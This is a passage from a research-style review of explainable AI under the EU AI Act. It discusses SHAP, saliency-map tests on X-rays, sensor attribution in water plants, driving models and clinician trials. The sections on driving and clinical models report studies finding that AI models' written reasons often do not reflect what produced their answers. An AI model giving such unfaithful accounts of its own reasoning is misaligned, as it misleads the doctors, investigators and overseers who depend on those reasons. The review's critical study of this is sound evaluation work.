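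A defender of SHAP could answer that the motor's bar points towards the alarm and the guards' bars point away from it, which is a sensible account of how each fact shifts the expected output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this kind of argument because the irrelevant input plays no part in producing or changing the output. Here, switching off the motor would make no difference while the guards are closed. Both accounts of the alarm are correct, but SHAP's describes shifts in the expected output, while the paper's describes what produces or would change the actual output. A chart that ranks inputs by bar length and labels the first one "most important" is harder to defend.

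Nobody has shown how often this happens in deployed models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question to future research. The AI Act doesn't define relevance, so a provider that reports SHAP values is not clearly breaking a rule, but it should say which meaning of relevance it uses. Article 86 requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision, and a set of facts that was enough to produce the result seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by a reason than SHAP values do.

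### Whether a rule can require explanations to be both simple and accurate

An exact, readable copy of the whole model would avoid these disputes, but Rao (2025) argues in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that complex models cannot have one. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation with a substantially shorter program than the model must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the shorter program would also compute the model, and the model would be less complex than assumed.

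Each permitted level of error therefore has a minimum explanation length, and a rule that caps the length below that minimum cannot be satisfied. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error, and says that Article 13 of the AI Act may be contradictory.

The first step is correct and almost true by definition. The conclusion also requires the unavoidable error to be large enough to matter, which the proof does not establish. The proof covers every possible input, so a copy that differs from an X-ray network only on images of random static counts as inaccurate. The guaranteed error is only the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which for a probability could be 0.001 or less. For a yes-or-no output, any error reverses the answer, but the single input on which the copy fails may never occur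 in practice. Rao acknowledges that nobody can generally compute the length of the shortest program, so a regulator could not use it to check a real model.

An explanation such as "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" can be short and exactly true however complex the model is, because, like many explanations, it does not copy the model. Rao also proves that, at any given length, the best explanation of the cases near one input is at least as accurate as the best explanation of the whole model. Article 86 and the GDPR right concern decisions about one person, so they require only the easier, local kind of explanation. Rao recommends setting the relevant inputs and the tolerable error separately for each purpose, which fits these laws well.

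Article 13 limits neither the length nor the error of an explanation, so it can't be infeasible in Rao's sense. A future harmonised standard could be infeasible if, for example, it required a list of at most ten rules that agreed with the network on 99.9% of X-rays. Some networks might fail this requirement whatever explanation method the provider tried. The provider would then have to choose a simpler model, which Rudin would probably welcome.

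Rao's argument is strongest against claims that cover every input, such as the claim that an aircraft component has no unintended behaviour, which EASA wants explanations to support. A simplified copy of the component may differ from it on the dangerous inputs.

### Testing for causes in the model and in a simulator

Developers can obtain causal evidence about a model by experiment. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a paper on AI analysis of digitised tissue slides, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) require such evidence for any claim that a highlighted region drove a prediction. They say an explanation has causal validity if changing the region it highlights changes the model's prediction. They distinguish this from causability, which is whether the explanation helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding of causes. If a model depends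 on the edge of a slide, a heat map highlighting that edge would have causal validity but low causability. It would still be useful to a developer, because it would reveal that the model is defective.

The basic faithfulness test, blanking out a highlighted region, is more informative if the tester also blanks out an unimportant region for comparison. A deletion curve extends this test by recording how quickly the prediction falls as regions are removed in order of importance. An insertion curve records how the prediction changes as they are added back. Innani and colleagues advise blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue, because a black square doesn't resemble anything on a real slide and the model may react to the square itself.

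They also recommend ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in which the developer removes the important inputs and trains a new model. This can mislead. In the sensor example, a new model trained without sensor 2 would learn to copy sensor 1 and stay perfectly accurate, so the test would rate sensor 2 as unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. ROAR measures whether the remaining data can substitute for the removed inputs, not whether the deployed model used them.

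Covering one region at a time also fails when either of two regions is enough. If a slide contains two tumours, the model may still report cancer after a tester covers either one, and the test would suggest that neither mattered. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, deal with this by testing sets of causes. They studied simulated cars with neural controllers that crashed on tracks with obstacles, and defined two kinds of explanation:

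- A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone.
- A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash.

In this example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, though those two alone would not cause it. An engineer therefore needs a set like 3, 5 and 6 to reproduce the failure, but a set like 1 and 3 to prevent it.

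An exact search quickly becomes impractical as the number of obstacles grows. The team's algorithm removes random groups of obstacles, reruns the simulator, and records which removals changed the outcome. It gives higher scores to obstacles in small successful groups, removes obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes, and then puts back any whose removal was not needed. With 15 to 19 obstacles, the algorithm took fewer runs on every track than an exhaustive search, but the reduction varied widely. On one track, the number of runs fell from 161 to 52, and on another only from 340 to 324.

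Yaacov and colleagues then used the necessary sets to search for similar scenes without the crash. Their method always found one in the simpler simulator, but so did random changes to the scene. In the more demanding simulator, their method succeeded more often than the alternatives, and in both simulators it usually needed smaller changes.

The approach suits the case of the car that braked for a bridge's shadow. If a radar echo would also have triggered the braking, the car would still brake with the shadow edited out, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the shadow played no part. Removing both would reveal the full cause. Sufficient sets also resemble the triggering conditions that developers look for under ISO 21448.

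The method needs a simulator that reproduces the failure and assumes that removing one obstacle does not move another, and real investigations will often not meet these conditions. The assumption fails for the faulty valve, which drives both sensors, so the engineers would need a model of how the plant's parts affect one another. "Preventing the crash" means only that the car no longer fails in the same way, so it might still hit a different obstacle. Because the controller remains a black box, the result identifies what in the scene led to the crash but not which part of the software to repair.

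### Which legal purposes need causal evidence

The table sorts the main legal purposes by the causal evidence they need.

| Legal purpose | Causal evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Telling a person how different data would have changed an automated decision (GDPR) | About the model |
| Explaining the software's role in a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | About the model |
| Supporting a claim that an X-ray network ignores hospital markers | About the model |
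| Establishing why an automated car or a robot caused an accident | About the model and the world |
| Showing that a device improves doctors' decisions | About the world |
| Reporting accuracy in the instructions for use | None |
| Keeping logs and records of software versions | None |

If a model makes the loan decision, an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan needs evidence only about the model. The insulin counterfactual, however, describes the patient's score, not the disease. No duty discussed so far requires a hospital to give treatment advice in an explanation, and a hospital that presents a counterfactual as medical advice would be claiming more than the method can support.

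Accident investigators need both kinds of evidence because a model can work as designed while responding to a false reading. Rerunning the warning model would show that it relied on sensor 2, but someone would still have to inspect the valve.

Studies that compare doctors with and without a device provide causal evidence of the device's effects without requiring an explanation of the model. Accuracy figures require even less, only a count of correct and incorrect results on representative cases. According to Innani and colleagues, a panel of 37 experts convened by the European oncology society ESMO took a similar view of AI tests for cancer, classing performance and generalisability as essential and explainability as only recommended.

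## Tests of explanations against known answers

Researchers can test an explanation by setting up a case where they already know part of the answer. They can erase what a network has learned and check whether its heat map changes, ask radiologists to mark the disease on a film, or record which sensor an attacker manipulated. These designs test different things. For example, a radiologist's marking shows where the disease is, but the network may have used something else.

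### Heat maps on medical images

If a saliency map reflects a network's reasoning, it should change when that reasoning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the model test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In the data test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

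Grad-CAM passed, and so did plain gradients, which show how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps hardly changed in either case, even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. On a chest X-ray, such a map might trace the ribs and heart neatly whatever the network had learned.

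For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the team measured similarity. One map still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised several layers. The correlation remained high when the team ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to zero almost immediately when it included them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of randomisation tests depend on the images and the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the correct region was known. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images. A failed test is therefore a reason to doubt a method on that kind of image, but not proof that the method fails everywhere. A pass shows only that the map depends on what the network learned.

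Comparing saliency maps with radiologists' markings is a harder test of location. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) applied seven methods to networks that detect ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group marked the same films as a human benchmark. A map scored a hit if its highest point lay inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% below the human benchmark, and 65.9% below for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places.

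Saporta and colleagues concede that they can't easily tell whether a miss comes from the map or the network. Their network recognised support devices, such as tubes, almost perfectly, yet the map's peak lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks that seemed to detect the disease very accurately but did much worse on films from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted lettering and other features outside the lungs. When the team swapped markers between films, the predictions changed, which confirmed the fault the maps had suggested. This is good evidence that heat maps can help developers who look for a recurring pattern across many films, but a radiologist with only one patient's map cannot look for such a pattern.

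Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether saliency maps can warn of individual classifier errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on films from one American hospital, then tested both at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On Stanford films that radiologists had also marked, the hit rate of Grad-CAM saliency maps was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false alarms, so a reliable warning would have been valuable.

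The team gave each map a plausibility score:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the heat that falls inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

Evenly spread heat gives a score of 1. If plausible maps accompanied correct findings, a correct finding would usually have a higher $E$ than a false alarm. For the convolutional network at its training hospital, the correct finding had the higher $E$ in 48% of pairs of a correct finding and a false alarm, about what chance would produce. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the decision threshold, ranked 65% of pairs correctly. Adding $E$ to an error detector based on confidence did not raise that share by more than about one percentage point at any hospital.

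In Hanoi, adding $E$ made the detector worse for the convolutional network. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often than others with the same confidence, so the detector counted concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the relation was reversed. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi findings cut the false alarm rate from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest $E$ cut it only to 50.3%.

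False alarms usually come from something in the chest that resembles disease, so their maps look plausible too. The mathematics of this kind of convolutional network is another reason not to expect the map to be an independent check on the score. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map's values add up to a multiple of the network's score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows the location of the same evidence that produced the score.

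The maps of both networks had passed the randomisation test, so a map can depend on what a network learned and still be useless for spotting its mistakes. However, $E$ is a coarse measure that could expose a network that relies on a marker in the corner of the film, but not one that relies on the wrong part of the lung. Chapagai and colleagues did not test other warning signs, such as disagreement between explanation methods.

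### Naming the manipulated sensor in an industrial plant

The known answer is clearer in industrial control, because the people who stage an attack on a test plant can record which component they manipulated. The AI in these tests is usually an anomaly detector. It predicts the next value of every sensor and actuator (a valve, pump or other device that acts on the process) and raises an alarm when the total prediction error is too large. The alarm alone does not identify the faulty component, so researchers apply attribution methods and check whether the manipulated component ranks first.

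*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) reports the broadest of these tests, with five detectors, eight attribution methods and 156 manipulations. The data came from two water systems in Singapore (SWaT and WADI) and a simulated chemical plant. Earlier studies had reported good results from as few as two attacks. Fung and colleagues first tested the simplest method from those studies, which attributes an anomaly to the component with the largest prediction error. With the best detector for this purpose, a convolutional network, the manipulated component ranked first in 39% of detected cases and in the top ten in 68%.

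SHAP and the other attribution methods did worse than the simple ranking by error when the team applied them at the moment of the alarm. For the convolutional network, the manipulated component was on average 22% of the way down SHAP's list and 19% of the way down the ranking by error, or about eleventh and tenth place in a plant with 51 components.

The timing of the alarms explains much of the failure. In one attack on SWaT, someone raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which shut down a filtering stage. One detector sounded the alarm more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had drifted in response. In other cases the alarm came so early that the data were still mostly normal readings. When the team instead used a window of data that began when the attack did, the results of LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security work, improved from 25% to 11% of the way down the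 list.

An operator facing a live alarm does not know when the attack began, but an investigator with stored data may be able to work it out. LEMNA also did about as well on attacks that the convolutional detector missed. Attributions therefore seem better suited to investigation than to live alarms, if the plant has kept its data.

The rankings also depend on the type of component. LEMNA placed continuously adjustable actuators about 3% of the way down the list on average, but on/off valves and similar devices 25% to 29% down, probably because the methods treat "on" and "off" as ordinary numbers. A weighted combination of methods did better than any single method. Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate the usefulness of hypothetical lists of five suspect components. Lists that missed the responsible component half the time scored 1.6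 out of 5, and lists that missed it 10% of the time scored 4.1.

In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) changed the values that replace a suspect sensor's readings. Their method takes these values from the same sensor during normal periods when the other sensors behaved similarly, then measures how far the anomaly score falls. A manipulated sensor stands out because its readings do not fit those from the rest of the plant. On SWaT, the method's three top-ranked components included, on average, 54% of those manipulated, compared with 39% for *ShaTS* (2025), a version of SHAP for time series, and 5.5% for an ordinary version of SHAP.

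This success is compatible with Janzing and colleagues' advice against using conditional values to explain a model. They want to know which inputs the model used, whereas a plant operator wants to know which component someone tampered with. Correlations between sensors can help locate the tampering, although they can mislead about which inputs the model used.

Other results are more favourable but harder to compare. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports that a causal model of the plant ranked the main cause first in 78.4% of cases, compared with 48.7% for Integrated Gradients. It says the model correctly identified a water-level sensor as the cause in attack 1 of SWaT, a public dataset chosen because the answers are known. *ShaTS* uses the same dataset, and its method also identified the level sensor, but the paper lists a valve as the target of attack 1. Unless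 the two papers number the attacks differently, the same answer counts as correct in one and wrong in the other.

*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports 51 successes in 53 real failures of ventilation devices. An attribution counted as a success if it identified at least one measurement associated with the fault. That may be enough for a technician who will inspect the device anyway, but it is a much easier test than identifying a single manipulated component out of 51 components.

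Theory shows how a healthy sensor can get the blame. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, consider two correlated sensors and a detector whose score rises as a set of readings becomes less likely in normal operation. Suppose sensor 1 shows its average value and an attack pushes sensor 2 to $M$ standard deviations above its own average. With correlation $\rho$, and leaving out constants, their formula gives sensor 1 a Shapley value of

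$$\phi_1=\frac{\rho^2}{4(1-\rho^2)}\,M^2$$

Sensor 1's reading looks normal by itself but is very unlikely in combination with sensor 2's, and Shapley values divide that surprise between the two sensors. For $\rho=0.9$ and $M=5$, sensor 1 gets about 27 and sensor 2 about 39. An operator who investigates the highest value first would go to sensor 2, which is the right one. But if the attack is large enough, software that flags every sensor above a fixed threshold will almost certainly flag both. Blum and colleagues found this in simulations, whereas a test of sensor 1's reading alone rarely raised a false alarm.

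The result depends on the detector. In *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) replaced the detector with a mathematically optimal one, designed with knowledge of what attacked readings look like. With this detector, the Shapley test and the simpler single-sensor test make identical decisions if the sensors are independent. For two strongly correlated sensors and an attack that adds a constant, the Shapley test is better if the correlation is positive and worse if it is negative. An engineer choosing between the tests therefore needs to know how the plant's sensors are correlated.

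### Driving models and the reasons that language models write

Driving researchers can test an explanation by changing the scene and running the model again. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a network that steers from camera images and shows which regions it gives most weight. They covered each highlighted region in turn and kept only those whose removal changed the steering. Some regions had no influence, so an engineer who trusted the unfiltered map might have blamed a swerve on a roadside sign that did not cause it.

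Newer driving models combine vision, language and control. They write a reason, such as "slowing for a pedestrian on the right", and plan a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that further training improved the consistency between the model's reasoning and its actions by 37%. Consistency matters because a car that announces a stop and then accelerates is defective, but consistency doesn't show that the reason produced the action. A model could choose the path from its speed and route and then write a reason to match.

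*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether a driving model's plans depend on its written reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered driving scores only slightly, while removing data on the car's own motion and route lowered them a great deal. The paper concludes that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training and did not determine the plan. The reasoning may still describe a scene correctly, but an accident investigator should not treat it as a record of how the model produced its plan.

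In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 vision-language models questions about driving scenes with clear images, damaged images or no images. The models often gave plausible answers without an image, drawing on general knowledge and clues in the question. A model's stated reason can therefore sound like a description of the road even when the model has not used the camera.

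Clinical models have the same weakness. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used one language model to change individual facts in medical questions and measured how the changes affected another model's answers. They compared the facts that affected the answers with those the model's explanations presented as important, and found that some explanations were misleading about the evidence. Zaman and Srivastava's argument that a short text must leave things out can defend an explanation that omits an influential fact, but not one that cites a symptom that had no effect on the answer. However, changing one fact at a time can miss a symptom the model used if another symptom was enough to produce the same answer, as with the slide that contains two tumours.

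Moll, Graf and colleagues (2025) tested six models on chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. They planted misleading cues in the text or the image and examined the models' written reasoning. Commercial models scored 25.0% and openly available models 1.4% on attributing their answers to what had actually influenced them, although some openly available models answered just as accurately. Models that mentioned a planted cue did not necessarily ground their reasoning in the image. Models have improved quickly since, but the study gives no reason to assume that more accurate models explain their answers more faithfully.

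In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) also say it is unclear whether a model's output is faithful to the reasoning it shows. A manufacturer therefore cannot use doctors' approval of written reasons to show that those reasons are faithful.

### Why metrics rank the same methods differently

Most products have no recorded attack or planted cue to test explanations against, so developers use general metrics. Suppose the X-ray network from earlier sections gives a patient a probability of 0.80. A hospital marker contributes 0.40 of this, the lower left lung 0.20, the area beside the heart 0.10 and the upper right lung nothing. The remaining 0.10 is the output when all four regions are blurred. Map P shows these contributions exactly. Maps Q and R show no contribution from the marker and rank the lower left lung first, the area beside the heart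 second and the upper right lung third.

A deletion metric averages the probabilities on the deletion curve, which the tester records while blurring the regions in the map's order. A lower average is better. For map P, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, which average 0.32. For Q and R, they are 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.10, which average 0.50.

A sensitivity metric compares the map for film $x$ with the map for a nearly identical film $x'$:

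$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)|}{\sum_i |\phi_i(x)|}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the map's value for region $i$, and 0 means perfect stability. Suppose the method behind P uses random samples, and on the new film it moves 0.10 from the marker to the lower left lung. The changes add up to 0.20 and the original values to 0.70, so the result is 0.29. Q does not change, and R moves 0.05 from one region to another, which gives 0.14.

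An agreement metric counts how many of the top regions two methods share. P's top two are the marker and the lower left lung, while the top two for both Q and R are the lower left lung and the area beside the heart. P therefore shares one of its two regions with each of the others, and Q and R share both.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Average agreement with the other maps (higher is better) |
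|---|---|---|---|
| P, correct about the network | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Q, ignores the marker | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| R, ignores the marker | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

The only map that shows the network's dependence on the marker ranks first on the deletion metric and last on the other two. A radiologist would probably also prefer Q or R, because they highlight the lungs. The rankings differ because the metrics measure different qualities. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that their maps are correct when the methods share the same error.

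Even a single metric can reverse its ranking. Innani and colleagues warn that the network may react to a black square placed over the marker. If it does, the probability might fall by only 0.05. P's average would then be 0.60 and Q's 0.57, and the metric would rank the misleading map first.

Published results disagree in the same way. For Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network, the plausibility scores of Grad-CAM and SHAP maps correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, while LIME's scores correlated with the other two at only 0.06 to 0.45. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, found no method best overall. Gradient-based methods were fast but coarse, while methods that alter the input gave more detail but were slower and less robust.

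*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) lists many settings that can affect a test's result, including what replaces deleted inputs, the order of deletion, the random seed and the similarity measure. A provider could also design its explanations, or choose how to test them, so that they look acceptable without being faithful.

A certifier who needs a pass mark can't take a number such as 0.40 from one paper and apply it to another product. A pass mark is meaningful only if the standard also fixes the test images, the replacement for deleted regions and the number of repeated runs. It would help to require every explanation method to beat a simple alternative on the same data. Fung and colleagues used the ranking by error as the alternative, and Chapagai and colleagues used the network's confidence. In both studies, the explanations often failed to beat it.

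It is easier to set a pass mark for tests with a known answer, because their result is a share of cases, which anyone can understand. A standard could require a method to rank the manipulated component among the five most likely causes in 90% of staged faults, which is close to what Fung and colleagues' respondents found useful. The certifier would still have to judge whether the staged faults resemble real ones. A randomisation test can first rule out obviously unsuitable methods, but passing it should not count further in a method's favour.

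### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid most of these tests by using a model that people can read. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Users then have reason to doubt both the model and the explanation. The results above support this part of her argument.

She then argues that the opaque model is often unnecessary. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and she thinks at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. Her best-known example is a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that can use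 more than 130 items of information. A clerk's typing error is also much easier to notice when the prediction comes from three rules than when it comes from a secret formula.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well. A milder version would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. Developers could easily include this comparison in the technical file under the AI Act, which already has to describe the main design choices, and an assessor could check the comparison without an explanation metric.

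Of the three sectors, her argument looks strongest in industrial control, because each column of data is a named sensor or valve. Fung and colleagues accept that operators are less likely to need attributions if the detector uses physical equations, and that a broken rule can itself explain an alarm. But engineers need detailed knowledge of the plant to write the equations or rules. Using a simple detector isn't enough either. The two simplest detectors in the study, which treat each sensor separately, ranked the manipulated component first in only 8% and 18% of cases, because they can't account for how one component affects another.

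Critics of interpretable models usually point to images, because single pixels mean nothing. Rudin's group responded with prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and display the matches. The network still computes similarity internally, however, and Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that image compression or small, deliberately chosen noise could produce matches that made no sense to a person. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* finds that such networks can involve a trade-off between readability and accuracy. Seth and Sankarapu write that researchers later found many supposedly interpretable designs to be unfaithful, so a developer's claim that a model is readable needs testing too.

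Driving makes the problem harder because a car has to recognise pedestrians in camera images in a fraction of a second, and no short list of rules can do that. Engineers can still make part of the system readable by having a neural network report the objects it detects and a rule-based planner decide when to brake. For the car that stopped for a bridge's shadow, the planner's record would explain the braking but not why the network mistook the shadow for a vehicle. A driving model that goes directly from camera images to a planned path lacks even that partial record, and a written reason can replace it only if tests show that the reason is faithful.

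## Experiments with doctors, drivers and operators

Article 14 of the AI Act and the FDA's independent-review criterion are both based on the assumption that people who understand the basis for an output are better at rejecting a wrong one. Researchers can test this by giving some participants AI advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one, and making some of the advice wrong. If explanations support oversight, participants who see them should reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice.

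*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, most of which focus on understanding, trust and performance. These measures can miss failures of oversight. A radiologist could understand a heat map, trust the network more because of it and finish sooner, yet still accept a false alarm. Even a rise in average accuracy does not prove better oversight, because people who follow a mostly correct AI more closely make fewer mistakes overall but repeat more of the AI's mistakes.

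### Automation bias and the limits of measuring trust

Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up, so the results may not carry over to a real product.

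People's reported trust in AI is a poor guide to how they act on its advice. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that they had noticed the errors. Reliance on AI advice also varies between settings. The pilot study contrasts its result with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and mostly kept to their own judgement.

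Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose significantly between the two. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, attributions, counterfactuals and rules all increased clinicians' trust in a risk model and their understanding of it. These increases don't show that the clinicians would catch more of the model's errors.

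### Heat maps from a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states completed an online survey. According to The Hospitalist, the team randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

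Each clinician reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician assessed three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI as a baseline, six came with AI predictions, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

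Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the team had biased on purpose. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, this model's maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

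The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw the heat maps were about two percentage points more accurate than those who did not, a difference too small to rule out chance. They were still about nine points less accurate than clinicians working without AI. In the group without heat maps, accuracy fell mostly because clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have (lower specificity), and the heat maps did little to correct this.

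Poor heat maps are unlikely to explain the result. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps showed a model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the disease, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. The maps showed the model's fault about as plainly as a heat map can, so even a faithful explanation may not help the person who has to act on it. To use such a map, a clinician has to know what the colours mean, recognise highlighted collarbones as a warning, and then set aside a prediction that may already have seemed plausible.

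One limit of the study is that clinicians filling in a web survey have no patient in front of them and can't ask for another test. The participants were also younger than average and were not specialists in reading images. Such specialists might have understood the maps better.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. The figure does not support that argument, because accuracy fell further without explanations. The heat maps did not protect clinicians from the biased model, but there is no sign that they worsened its effect.

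### Clinician trials of 2025 and 2026

The most favourable recent result comes from a test of written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw a different type of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

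Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone. The list of five diagnoses brought no clear benefit. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing this reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their data support the gain in accuracy better than that explanation of it. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who read its reasoning adopted the wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. Those who saw the diagnosis alone did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. Reading the reasoning did not make the radiologists better at rejecting errors, although it made them somewhat more likely to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right more often when it had to reason step by step, in 80% of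 cases compared with 75%, so the radiologists who read its reasoning received better advice. The reasoning still showed a benefit in a regression that adjusted for this difference. The benefit was no longer significant when the team compared only cases in which the advice was equally correct in every format, but this comparison left out many of the cases in which AI could have made a difference.

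Oversight was much worse with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list adopted the model's top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. They still found the AI about as helpful as the other groups did, so a manufacturer that chose its display by asking users which they preferred might have picked this one.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that explanations did not help the physicians they studied. They gave 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions and an AI's suggested diagnosis. Different groups saw the suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with similar images, or with reasons written by a language model. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. Digital Health Insights reports that accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the suggestion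 alone and by 17.7 points with the written reasons, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that incorrect advice did not mislead the clinicians. However, the physicians' accuracy started at only 11.5%, so it had little room to fall, and this task could hardly have revealed the harm that Dratsch and colleagues found among radiologists. Wrong advice did more damage when physicians saw it before making their own diagnosis than when they saw it afterwards.

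The same team asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The table shows how AI help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What the participant saw | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
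| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

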